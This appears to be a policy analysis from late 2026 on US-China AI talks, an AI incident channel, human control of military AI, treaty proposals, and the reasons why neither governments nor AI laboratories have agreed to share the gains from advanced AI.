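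On 3 December the White House met the signatories of the AI accord and announced dates for the first steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies have hired auditors, but will find it harder to tell whether those auditors see enough to do their job.

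### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI within the trade negotiations of September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) contrasted those talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump said on 24 September that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position.

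A day later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi had also agreed on an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), meant to let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident. Bessent negotiated the arrangement with Vice Premier He Lifeng (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*).

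In a speech in early November, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes him directly. Such an exchange could reduce accidents in both countries. Each government could also learn something about how good the other's unreleased models are, so either might limit what it shares.

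It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met again by the deadline. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but at an hour-long summit that also covered trade and Iran. Officials have not publicly described a separate session with its own agenda or result.

Bessent said the presidents had agreed at the Shenzhen summit that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI must not take major military action by itself. In Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting, Xi asks for coordination against security risks and for AI to remain under human control, without mentioning a military agreement. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks.

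TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. They have not said what counts as a major action, or how much a human must do to be "involved". In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower promise, affirming that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in its written account.

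Trump then announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", again without details. His tone had changed since he ruled them out eight weeks earlier, though at the summit itself he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Both governments could agree to all of this even if they were certain who would win. A warning about an AI system that has escaped control helps the government that receives it, whether that government is ahead or behind, and human control over weapons reduces the danger of an accidental war for both. The dialogue is therefore weak evidence about their beliefs, and it doesn't bring a sharing agreement much closer, except by giving officials practice in talking to each other.

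### What the published proposals assume

Researchers have gone further than governments, but many of their proposals address problems other than uncertainty about who will lead. Finke's proposed treaty between China and NATO members, for example, would cap training compute to limit risk. He puts the American lead at about seven months and expects it to last.

The size of that gap affects the treaty's terms. If the leader mainly wants to reduce risk, a larger gap allows the treaty to use conditions that track the real danger more closely, even if they are harder to verify or have less precedent. With a smaller gap, the parties would rely more on simple conditions that both can check. He notes that a fuller analysis could include each state's beliefs about its chance of reaching a given capability first, but he leaves these out for simplicity. His seven-month figure therefore describes today's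 models and does not predict who will win.

The paper is mainly about how the treaty should end. None of the eight arms-control and environmental agreements that Finke examined sets conditions for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with early withdrawal by individual members. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify when development can safely continue. Members would have a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

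A member would have to give four months' notice, to match the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

If a treaty to share gains had the same clause, a leader that saw victory coming five months ahead could give notice and leave before it owed anything. The treaty would have to require notice further ahead than the winner could foresee its victory, or forbid withdrawal. Finke expects states to resist giving up that much sovereignty, especially since he assumes that no member can switch off another's chips.

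*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways for countries to share the benefits of AI: giving others compute or data, widening access to AI systems, and passing on some of the money. The three motives it lists are to help poorer countries grow, to help them control their own technology, and to advance the leading countries' own geopolitical aims, for example by winning partners for the rules they favour.

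The last motive applies even when everyone knows who has won. A leader can offer access to its AI in exchange for alliances, or for chips or energy from another country. Exchange is therefore a more durable reason to share than insurance, but the leader decides how much to give and to whom, and is likely to give least to its main rival.

Both governments already do some of this. Xi has made offers to developing countries, and the American Action Plan aims to export complete packages of chips, models and software to allies, but neither programme includes any commitment to the other superpower. Trump has sent a mixed message about the American exports, saying in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

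### Why nobody has agreed to share

Three explanations seem plausible: the favourite may be too confident of winning to share, the rivals may not trust each other to keep a promise to share, or they may not want to share at all.

Confidence explains American behaviour fairly well. A government that is almost sure of winning asks for nearly the whole prize, and no Chinese leader could easily defend such terms at home. But the laboratories have no sharing agreement either, although their race is close enough to make one valuable. Confidence alone could explain this only if several laboratories each overrated their own chances. That is possible, since founders and investors tend to be optimistic, but Altman's letter about a world of many AGI companies suggests he was not certain that his company would be the only winner.

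Distrust is also a better explanation for the states than for the laboratories. American companies can sign contracts that American courts will enforce, at least until one of them becomes too powerful to sue. Washington and Beijing have no such court, and they accuse each other of bad faith over chips, distillation and monopoly. Their agreements fit this explanation, because neither the incident channel nor the promise about weapons makes one side depend on a large future payment from the other. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects them to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, partly to build trust.

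Distrust usually defeats a proposal after someone has made it. Governments have argued for decades about how to verify limits on nuclear weapons because they wanted the limits. Washington and Beijing have had no comparable public argument about how to verify the sharing of AI profits. They may have decided in advance that sharing was hopeless, or never wanted it.

Lack of interest best explains why governments and laboratories have not agreed to share the gains from AI. The American government describes its aim as dominance, which sharing would defeat. For the laboratories, part of the reason is that their investors can protect themselves without such an agreement by owning stakes in competing companies. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring and agreed a few weeks later to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so it gains if either company wins. Google part-owns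 Anthropic while competing with it. A pact to pool profits might also break American antitrust law, though a donation to the public under a windfall clause would be less likely to do so.

Governments may just be slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Shenzhen understanding followed the first AI talks by about two months, which is quick for diplomacy, but it covered only the easiest part of the subject.

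The explanations make different predictions, so later events could separate them:

| Event | If confidence is the obstacle | If distrust is the obstacle | If lack of interest is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model takes the overall lead | Washington becomes more willing to share | Little change | Washington tries only to regain the lead |
| Experts find a reliable way to secure payment in advance | Little change | Talks about sharing begin | Little change |
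| A favourite's private forecasts leak | They show near-certain victory | They show real doubt | They show real doubt |

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 was a mild version of the first event, because it unsettled American opinion without taking the lead. Washington responded with accusations of distillation and later tightened chip controls. It also began talking to Beijing about incidents and guardrails, but made no public move to share the gains. If only confidence in winning had kept it from sharing, the scare should have made it slightly more willing to share. The episode therefore favours lack of interest as the explanation, but one scare that faded within months is weak evidence.
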